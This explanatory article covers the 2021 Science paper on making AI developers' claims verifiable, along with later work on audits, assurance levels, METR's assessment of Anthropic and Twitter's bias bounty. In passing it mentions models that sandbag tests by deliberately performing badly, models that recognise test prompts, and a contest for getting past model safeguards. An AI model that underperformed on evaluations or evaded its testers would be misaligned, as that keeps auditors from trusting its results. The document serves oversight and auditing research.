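# "Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI" (Science, 2021): how to check what AI developers claim

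## What the article proposed and what makes a claim verifiable

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a short policy article by Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield and ten colleagues, appeared in the journal *Science* on 10 December 2021. It discusses how the companies and laboratories that build artificial intelligence (AI) could show outsiders that they act responsibly. Avin, the lead author, worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The others came from universities in Britain, Canada and Switzerland, from institutes such as the Alan Turing Institute in London and Mila in Montreal, and from OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. The two who worked at OpenAI also received funding from it, so the group included people from the industry whose conduct it wanted others to check.

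The article condenses and updates *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a much longer report that Brundage, Avin and 57 co-authors published in April 2020. That project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, and was meant to cover trust in AI development in general. As outside reviewers commented on the drafts, the organisers narrowed the subject to a more manageable question: which of an AI developer's statements can somebody else check?

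Avin and colleagues cite a 2019 count of over 80 organisations that had published and adopted "AI ethics principles", and more have joined since. The principles contain similar promises of safe and secure systems, protection against misuse, privacy, fairness, decisions that people can understand and challenge, and somebody to hold accountable when things go wrong. An organisation can adopt all of them without changing anything that an outsider could observe. Brundage and colleagues draw a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind the aircraft rather than on assurances from the manufacturer's publicity department. In 2020, AI had few equivalents of these.

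In the University of Cambridge's press release for the article, Avin argued that companies have a reason to be trustworthy once governments and the public can tell trustworthy developers from "the snake-oil salesmen, and the clueless". Until then, "there is a lot of pressure to cut corners". Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants, and only one spends six months testing it for bias. If buyers cannot see the difference, the careful company has spent the money, launched late and gained nothing. A company may also be willing to be careful if its rivals are, but it has no way of knowing whether they are, which is why Brundage and colleagues feared a "race to the bottom". This argument is based on incentives, not data, and it assumes that buyers would act on the difference if they could see it.

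### What counts as a verifiable claim

"Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI" uses the phrase "verifiable behavior" without defining "verifiable". In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong, and if people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. Computer scientists also use "verification" for mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Brundage and colleagues mostly use the term more loosely, for evidence that makes a claim more or less probable, and the attainable certainty varies from case to case.

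The sample claims show how much verifiability depends on wording. One is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified". An inspector could catch a breach by comparing the access logs with the protocols. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, but no log could show whether a developer had kept it.

The 2020 report also uses a method from nuclear and aviation safety for laying out such cases, called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The claim is the assertion about the system, the evidence might be a test result or a design document, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. A test result therefore supports a claim only with an argument for why it is relevant, and a critic can accept the result but dispute the argument.

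### From "our system is safe" to something a tester can check

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as safe. Nobody can test that claim as worded. The company has to specify what counts as a harmful answer, who decides, how often such answers may occur, and whose requests count. For example, it might claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests from ordinary users lead to a harmful answer (the threshold here is arbitrary). A tester can then try to disprove the claim.

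How many requests does the tester need? If the true rate of harmful answers is p, then the chance of seeing n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants a clean run so long that a chatbot with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would achieve it less than 5% of the time:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

So supporting the claim takes about 3,000 random requests without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also calculates 2,995. Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation called the "rule of three". As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains for drug trials, if none of n participants has a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

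Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate of harmful answers were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a test of this length would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing no harmful answers. It does not mean that the chatbot has a 95% chance of being safe. A tester who wants to allow for even one harmful answer has to plan for about 4,700 requests. AdvBench, a widely used public set of adversarial prompts, has only 520, and Kaur calculates that a chatbot with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through all of them without a failure 59% of the time. Those 520 prompts are more than enough to test the weaker claim that the rate is below 1 in 100, which needs only 299.

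The arithmetic depends on two conditions, both harder to meet in practice than the required number of prompts. One is that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a template, and a chatbot that handles one prompt in a family well will probably handle the others well too. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, Kaur's correction makes 3,000 prompts worth about 880 independent ones.

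The other condition is that the requests resemble real use. Three thousand harmless answers about cooking would be no evidence about medical advice. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. That may be deliberate, because the designers wanted prompts like those of attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Still, a clean result on such a set can't be used to put an upper limit on the harm rate in ordinary use unless somebody shows that the two are linked. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), drawing on their work at OpenAI, add in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a model may recognise hand-written prompts as tests.

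The obvious remedy is to sample real requests. OpenAI's researchers have tried this by replaying past user conversations through a new model before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that a uniform sample of real traffic gave better estimates of the later failure rate than deliberately difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content, and worse estimates in the other three. But user conversations are private, so outsiders don't have the best material for testing the company's claim.

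Even a tester who met both conditions would have shown only that one version of the chatbot stayed under one threshold, for one definition of harm and one population of users, whereas the public wants to know whether the chatbot is safe. The first limit Brundage and colleagues list for their approach is that narrow properties of a system are easier to verify, while general ones tend to matter more to society. Rarer harms also need far more tests, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes almost 300,000 requests without a harmful answer. Rare harms still matter when a chatbot is widely used, because even a true rate just under 1 in 1,000 could produce close to a million harmful answers over a billion requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may give safe answers in a small trial and dangerous ones somewhere among billions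 of requests. They developed a method that extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test, and its forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries.

More tests would not fix the wording of a claim, however, because "safe" covers many different things and someone has to choose which ones count. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models, and found recurring weaknesses in what the tests measured, the tasks they used and how they scored answers, all of which undermined the conclusions people drew from them. A company can therefore pass an honest test of a narrow claim and let its customers believe that the test supports a more general one.

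Kaur does not conclude from this that safety tests are worthless, and that seems right. A developer can state exactly which claim a test supports. Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare failures. If a skilled team of attackers would extract a harmful answer from an unsafe model nine times in ten, but from an acceptable one only one time in ten, Kaur calculates that one complete but failed campaign by that team is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as some 4,400 prompts from a fixed list that draw no harmful answers. The rates are invented for the example, and according to Kaur almost no laboratory reports how often its own attackers succeed against a model known to be unsafe. But the example shows why a developer's claims might need several kinds of evidence from several kinds of people.

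### The seven mechanisms

Brundage and colleagues use the word "mechanism" for any process, system or approach that produces evidence about behaviour. Avin and colleagues propose seven of them:

- red teams, who examine a system as an adversary would;
- audit trails, the records of how a developer built, tested and ran a system;
- interpretability, the study of why a system gives the outputs it gives;
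- privacy-preserving machine learning, which trains and runs systems while exposing less of people's data;
- third-party audits, in which an independent body with access to confidential information checks a developer's claims;
- bias and safety bounties, paid to outsiders who find flaws;
- the sharing of AI incidents, so that others can learn from harm and near misses.

The article's only figure divides the list after the fourth item. Red teams, audit trails, interpretability and privacy techniques help developers improve their own processes and their handling of user data. Audits, bounties and incident sharing give outsiders a reason to evaluate developers and pass on what they find to users. This order makes sense because a developer with excellent records and a good internal red team may well build safer systems, but the public has only its word for that until an outsider checks. Red teams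 fit the division least well. Most worked inside large companies and government laboratories in 2021, which explains their place in the figure, but Avin and colleagues also wanted a community of red-team experts across organisations and suggested that independent third parties could do the work.

The 2020 report makes ten recommendations, each for a different mechanism, and groups them by whether they concern the institutions, software or hardware of AI development.

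| Mechanism | Heading in the 2020 report | Place in the *Science* article's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Red team exercises | Institutions | Developers' own practice |
| Audit trails | Software | Developers' own practice |
| Interpretability | Software | Developers' own practice |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Software | Developers' own practice |
| Third-party auditing | Institutions | Evaluation by outsiders |
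| Bias and safety bounties | Institutions | Evaluation by outsiders |
| Sharing of AI incidents | Institutions | Evaluation by outsiders |
| Secure hardware for machine learning | Hardware | Absent |
| Precise measurement of computing power | Hardware | Absent |
| Computing power for academics | Hardware | Absent |

The *Science* article omits the 2020 report's three hardware recommendations and gives no reason. The first is secure hardware, meaning chips with an isolated area that protects data or a model even from an intruder who controls the rest of the machine. The second is precise measurement of computing power, which would let an auditor notice that a company had more available than it reported using on a project, and ask where the rest went. The third is public money for computing power, so that academics can test industry's claims themselves.

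Two of the seven are fields of research more than procedures, and they need some explanation.

Interpretability is needed because most modern AI systems learn from data, and even their developers can't easily read the reasons for an answer from the numbers inside. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels an animal a wolf because there is snow in the background. If the wolves in the test pictures mostly stand in snow, the classifier may score very well. A tool that highlights the parts of the picture behind the answer would expose the mistake and let a checker predict errors on other snowy scenes, which a count of past errors cannot do. But the explanation is itself a claim that needs checking. It must give the user enough insight to judge the system, and it must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually does. Faithfulness is hard to test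 because there is no independent record of the model's reasons to compare the explanation with. Avin and colleagues add that developers must not use these techniques to give misleading explanations. They wanted common standards for each field of use, with tests of compliance, and in 2021 they described turning such principles into verifiable practice as a remaining challenge.

Privacy-preserving machine learning addresses the risk that someone will access the raw training data, infer personal details from the finished model, or steal the model. With federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only updates to a central server, so the raw data never leaves them. The model may still memorise some of that data. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding a controlled amount of random noise, which obscures individual contributions while preserving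 patterns in the group. Neither technique prevents theft of the model. Encrypted computation can help by letting a model train and run in encrypted form, though this requires considerably more computing and communication. It might also let an auditor examine a sensitive model more securely.

Brundage and colleagues explain the noise in differential privacy with a coin-flip survey. Each person asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer according to the second flip. If a share p of the population would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2. So if 40% of the answers are yes, the true figure is about 30%, and in a large survey the noise mostly cancels out. No single "yes" gives anyone away, because it may have come from the coin. Someone whose true answer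 is yes will say yes three times in four, and someone whose true answer is no will say it one time in four, so one reply can shift a snooper's odds by a factor of three at most. Differential privacy similarly limits what a dataset reveals about any one person's presence in it, which turns "we protect your data" into a quantified claim. That claim is again narrower than people may assume. Many would take privacy to mean that nobody can learn anything new about them from the data, and as Brundage and colleagues point out, differential privacy does not promise that.

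### What the authors left open

Avin and colleagues separate trust in a technology, which rests mainly on competence and reliability, from trust in people, which also depends on their motives and integrity. They leave motives mostly outside the scope of their proposals, a large exclusion for an article about whether developers deserve trust. An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it promised to run, but whether it would run them again next year, with a rival about to launch and nobody watching, depends on the people in charge.

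In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues are more open about the possibility that making a claim checkable will change nothing. They note that consumers, citizens and policymakers may never demand the evidence, and that people who say they care about privacy often choose products for convenience or brand loyalty instead. They add that the burden of checking should not fall on consumers. This is a problem for Avin's incentive argument, because a careful company gains nothing from being distinguishable if its customers do not care about the difference.

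Showing that a developer's claim is false doesn't guarantee a remedy, because the communities that suffer most from faulty AI often lack the political power to resist it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that regulation will be needed, both to make developers produce evidence for important claims and to limit uses of AI where the safeguards are too weak. Avin and colleagues also don't offer voluntary measures as a replacement for law, and they think audits can build trust only if failing one has meaningful consequences.

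One such law, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI regulation, was already in draft. Avin and colleagues cite it and note that it includes incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors, so the article cannot be credited with those parts of the EU's law. The 2020 report came before the draft and could have influenced it. But the overlap is weak evidence that it did, because finance and aviation had used audits for decades and the Commission's officials could have borrowed the idea from either.

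## Having an independent auditor check a developer's claims

Much of the evidence about an AI system is confidential, often for good reasons. Training data can contain private details about people, and publishing everything about a model would help the developer's competitors and perhaps criminals. Avin and colleagues recommend that, as in other industries, an outside auditor examine the confidential material and then either testify to the truth of the developer's claims or release the information in anonymised or aggregated form. The public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company selling the product.

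In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues describe four forms that auditing could take:

- an independent body audits developers, with government backing and the power to impose sanctions;
- several agencies do the auditing entirely within government;
- a private expert organisation, or a group of them, does it;
- the developer audits itself and publishes at least some of the results.

They did not choose between these. Their recommendation was a task force to study how to conduct and fund outside audits.

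In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues went much further. They propose private auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. Brundage, who was at OpenAI in 2020, had by then moved to AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. Two co-authors, Markus Anderljung and Adrian Weller, had also worked on the *Science* article. The paper does not cite that article, but it cites the 2020 report for its definition of AI and on tracking the use of computing power, and thanks Avin for feedback. It therefore continues a project by some of the same people, and is weak evidence that anyone else took up the idea. Several co-authors also work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became standard.

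### Fixing the claim and keeping the records

An auditor needs a claim that evidence could contradict. Suppose a developer says it tests every new model for the ability to help with cyberattacks and never releases one that fails. An auditor using the Claims, Arguments and Evidence method would split this into smaller claims and look for evidence on each. Test logs could show that the tests took place. A technical comparison could show that customers are using the model the company tested. A dated document could show that the company set the pass mark before it saw the results, and meeting minutes and interviews could reveal whether a manager overrode a failure. Brundage and colleagues like the method because it allows different types of evidence, which suits a field with no settled auditing techniques.

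The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. Avin and colleagues cite a proposal for audits that combine an independent risk assessment, standardised records, and a check on whether the developer follows guidelines and regulations. But in January 2026, frontier AI still had no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest drawing on laws, industry practice and the company's own promises. Those promises are often vague, and a company that has promised little can easily meet them.

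An audit can be right about one model and misleading about its developer, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an "abstraction error". The company may use a riskier model internally, or may change a filter the week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination, as when a chatbot that refuses harmful requests becomes part of a system that carries out long tasks. Or the public product may be secure while the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could steal the model and run it without safeguards. The paper therefore recommends that auditors assess whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions.

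Independent auditors need an audit trail to check a developer's claims. Avin and colleagues expect developers to record the sources of all their training data and the results of their pre-release assessments of risks and benefits. They also want records of what a system does in operation. In 2021, other industries had standards for such records, but no standards covered the range of AI applications. Avin and colleagues called for standards that are free and widely accessible. Competitors that agree on a standard can run into antitrust law, but Avin and colleagues think this is manageable if governments mandate the standard or if companies develop it voluntarily in an open process.

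### Choosing and paying the auditor

Avin and colleagues argue that audits can create trust only if people trust the auditors. That trust requires strong incentives to report accurately and protection for auditors who raise concerns. They hope that reputation and backing from governments and civil society will supply the incentives. Brundage and colleagues had considered licensing auditors, but doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field.

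Concern for their reputation has often failed to keep auditors independent when the audited company pays them. The energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal despite having an auditor, and *Frontier AI Auditing* cites it as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. A fee that does not depend on the result helps, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. In other fields, rules treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An AI auditor might find it hard to stay below such a threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

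Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry could pay auditors instead of the developer paying them. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues don't recommend any of these options yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress towards replacing developer payment by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, they would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors.

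"Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI" estimates that the lightest type of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most thorough would cost several million dollars a year. It describes these estimates as very uncertain.

### Access and the four assurance levels

How much an audit can establish depends mostly on what the auditor is allowed to see. With "black-box" access, an auditor can send a model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" access lies in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on an audit's access, length and methods, to indicate how much confidence a finding deserves.

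| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still has to assume | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with its written-out reasoning and some internal documents | That the company's statements are largely true | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use and safety decisions, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
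| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, given prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, physical inspections at short notice, tests of the hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Perhaps late 2027, given prompt investment |

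"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor at these levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but a company that deliberately hid a model would probably succeed. The two higher levels differ mainly in that they are meant to catch such deception.

The higher levels were not yet feasible because an auditor would have to know that nothing important was missing. Checking a model that a company presents is much easier than proving that the company has no others. Somebody can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Measuring computing power precisely, which the 2020 report proposed and the *Science* article omitted, is one possible remedy against secret training runs.

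Such measurement is technically difficult, and the evidence auditors need is often the information companies most want to protect. Cryptography may eventually help. A company can use a "zero-knowledge proof" to prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it, but the method was still too inefficient for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried protected hardware that hides the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the company, though only with small systems not in commercial use. Even a perfect inspection would go out of date, so the higher levels also need constant monitoring.

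During the audit, auditors should choose their own tests and set the criteria for success before they see the results. At AAL-2 they repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, attack the system themselves and look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. The company should promise not to train on the test questions. It can correct factual errors in the draft report, and the final version should give the scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. Company directors receive the full report, while the public may get only a summary that the auditor has confirmed as fair.

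### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. If models help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than the company's safeguards allow for. The assessment shows how an independent audit can work and where it falls short.

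According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, METR's team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The assessment resembles an audit at AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered one question, not the company's safety as a whole.

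METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was an index of test scores that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgment substantially uncertain.

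Anthropic had already stated in a public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was literally true on that indicator, but it left out uncertainty far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, and only someone with the private version could see how much.

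METR also disputed what Anthropic concluded from the numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so the filing does not show that METR had changed Anthropic's mind.

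Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

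This is much better than silent editing, and Anthropic's reason is serious. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn different conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a second auditor with the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps, and that an arbitrator should settle disagreements about redactions. Without these safeguards, the public has to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement because METR had less reason to flatter the company, though METR may need Anthropic's cooperation for its next assessment.

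### What happens after a bad result

Avin and colleagues made trust in audits conditional on "meaningful consequences" for failure. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, provides some evidence on how often companies react to bad results. (Casper is also a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.) They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse, meaning that they identified a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer, by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

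The researchers then looked for public responses. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding for it. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had influenced policy in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

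The study counts a developer as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or announced the fix without saying who had found the fault, so the 86% is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. A company may have reason to keep quiet, for instance if describing a fix would help attackers. The study also starts from published findings, so it could miss problems that evaluators reported privately and developers corrected before release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues say that government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems of this kind. The sample covers outside evaluations in general, many of which would not qualify as audits.

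Outsiders usually can't tell whether a warning led to anything. If developers' behaviour is meant to be verifiable, this is a failure even if every company has secretly fixed every fault. A simple remedy would be to require companies to respond in writing to each serious finding and let the evaluator test the fix. The Belfer Center paper calls for formal procedures of this sort, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, transport and finance.

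### Who has to prove what

Outside evaluation could also make developers less accountable. An engineer who designs a bridge has to show that it will stand. If AI companies may release anything that outsiders have not shown to be dangerous, the burden of proof falls on evaluators, who have less time, fewer staff and limited access. A company would then benefit from giving them as little access as possible, because they would find fewer faults. One sample conclusion at AAL-1 is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A marketing department could shorten this to "independently tested". Even an honest test that finds no faults may prove little, as in Section 1's example of 3,000 tests.

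*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors publish the assurance level and the limits of their work. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. At the assurance level AAL-2, the developer must supply a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe, and the auditors look for flaws in it and verify most or all of it. The paper also stresses that auditing should complement regulation, not replace it.

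These rules would put the burden of proof back on developers, but only if someone can enforce them. In a voluntary system, a company that dislikes an auditor's conclusion can switch auditors the next year or stop being audited. Its customers may also read more into an audit than the auditor intended. Accountants, for example, have struggled for decades with the public belief that a clean audit rules out fraud.

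### What the rules require

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found few substantive safety standards in existing law. Developers generally had to have a safety and security policy, but in some places it did not need to be detailed. The EU went further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act. Companies that sign the code must obtain independent external evaluations, including after a model's release, if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

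American rules have since moved towards audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of developers, and a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors. But hiring an auditor is easier than giving it enough time and access. An auditor with three weeks and black-box access would learn far less than METR did in eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

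There may also be too few auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI at the end of 2025, in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that firms could produce superficial audits if demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors. It proposes an oversight body that would inspect auditors and withdraw the accreditation of bad ones, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. That board still reported deficiencies in 40% of audits in 2022.

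## Paying and equipping outsiders to find flaws

Hired auditors can read confidential documents, but they are few and look into the questions their contracts cover. By 2021, much of what the public knew about harm from AI came from academics and investigative journalists. Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors, for example, found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm that affected millions of patients. Avin and colleagues note that academics and journalists had limited access to the systems they studied, and that developers often treated them as opponents. In 2019, customers complained on social media that the algorithm behind Apple's credit card was biased against women. Brundage and colleagues cite both cases and suggest that people might take such problems to the company first if it had a process for hearing them and paid for the information.

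Software companies once had similarly bad relations with the people who found flaws in their products. It helped to pay outsiders for reporting flaws ("bug bounties") and to give companies time to fix a flaw before the finder published it ("responsible disclosure"). Avin and colleagues wanted AI developers to pay for reports of bias and unsafe behaviour in the same way. They added that developers would still have a duty to look for problems before release, and should spend more on that too.

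### A red-team community

A company's own red team knows its systems well, but in 2021 these teams rarely shared what they learned. In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues proposed a cross-company community that would publish good practice, study cases together and hold workshops. People who had seen several companies' systems could recognise an attack that works on many of them, and small companies could share the cost of a team they could not afford alone.

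Trade secrets are the main obstacle. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, could learn a lot from one another's failures but compete too fiercely to want to share them. Antitrust law can also get in the way, which is a reason to have an independent third party do the testing. Brundage and colleagues also warn that if all red teams learn the same methods, they will miss the same flaws and give everyone a false sense of security.

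Parts of this community now exist. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, a contest with $300,000 in prizes for getting past the safeguards of models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Competitors can gain experience with different companies' models. But prize money also gives them a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves, at least until they are paid, so a contest does not replace the workshops and shared case studies that the 2020 report suggested.

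### How to run a bounty

A company that wants to run a bounty first has to decide which products people may test and which faults it will pay for. It needs a severity scale with a payment for each level, since a fault that exposes one user's data should earn less than one that exposes everybody's. It also needs people to judge the reports and fix the faults. It should also specify when the finder may publish. In software security, finders commonly give the company a fixed period to respond before going public, but AI had no comparable custom in 2020.

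Many bounties pay only the first person to report a fault, which is awkward for AI because one cause can produce many faults. For example, if a hiring tool marks down women who apply for engineering jobs, one person might report this for civil engineers and another for electrical engineers. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, suggests paying little or nothing for easy follow-up reports of the same problem, with a possible bonus for someone who maps its full extent. The organiser also needs a procedure for reports it disputes, and should be open about what it can change and how soon, according to advice quoted by Tech Monitor.

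Judging a security bug is fairly simple, because either someone can break in or they can't, but people disagree about which biases are harmful and what would be fair. A bias may also have no ready fix. A programmer can often repair a faulty line of code without touching the rest, but a model that has learned a bias from its data may need retraining on different data, and the new version may have other biases. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company might pay for a report of such a bias anyway, because users benefit from an accurate description of a system's faults even if nobody can correct them yet.

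They also warn that bounties can create perverse incentives. A badly specified bounty may draw talented people into work of little value, and there may be too few hunters for a lack of reports to be good evidence of safety. Suppose each hunter has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that 30 hunters all miss it is 0.98^30, or about 55%. With 300 hunters it falls to 0.2%. The 2% is invented, and hunters who think alike would do worse. A company that cites a lack of reports as evidence of safety should at least say how many people took part and how hard they tried.

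### Twitter's image-cropping bounty

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted on Twitter that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. The cropping algorithm, trained on recordings of eye movements, predicted which part of a picture people would look at first. Twitter, which had about 200 million daily users, had used it since January 2018. The company's machine-learning ethics team investigated and found that the algorithm tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter began to phase it out in May 2021.

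The team suspected that it had missed other problems and set up a public bounty in about four weeks (Tech Brew, *Behind the scenes*, 2021). Twitter's rules (2021) let anyone with a HackerOne account study the model and its code and submit an assessment of its harms from 30 July to 6 August 2021. The five prizes totaled $7,000, including $3,500 for the winner (Tech Brew, *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, 2021).

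Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, said scoring was the hardest part. Entries earned points for the type of harm, the damage it did and the number of users affected. They could earn more by explaining how the bias would hurt a community, or by covering more than one marginalised group. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, found the criteria thoughtful but objected to awarding points for the number of users affected. Small groups often suffer the worst harms, and a researcher who wanted to win would have had less reason to study problems affecting trans people, for example.

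Eight entries had arrived by the last evening, and about four times as many by the next morning. The team had less than 48 hours to grade them before four judges, some in-house and some from outside, chose the winners. Some entries that staff thought important scored too low for a prize, so they added honourable mentions on the spot. This was sensible, but it suggests the scoring had missed some of what mattered.

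The winner, Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss university EPFL, showed that the algorithm preferred faces that were young, slim and light-skinned. The second-placed entry found that in pictures of several people it almost never chose someone with white hair, according to a news report reposted by Hi-Network. The third found that the algorithm favoured memes in English over those in Arabic script, and another winner found that it preferred emojis with lighter skin. In one week and for $7,000, outsiders found several kinds of bias that Twitter's own four-month investigation had not covered.

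The bounty had less effect on the product. Twitter had already mostly dropped the algorithm, and it told reporters that the goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". It planned to use the lessons internally and hoped that other companies using the same eye-movement data would also learn from them. The bounty also led to headlines about Twitter's racist, ageist algorithm, which might deter other companies from running their own bounties.

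Avin and colleagues mention the bounty in the *Science* article, which came out four months later and so cannot have inspired it. The 2020 report could have, since Chowdhury commented on it and one of its co-authors, Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, judged the bounty. But Chowdhury said the idea came from a visit to the hacker conference DEF CON three years before the bounty, and J. B. Rubinovitz, another co-author of the 2020 report, had published a proposal for bias bounties in 2018.

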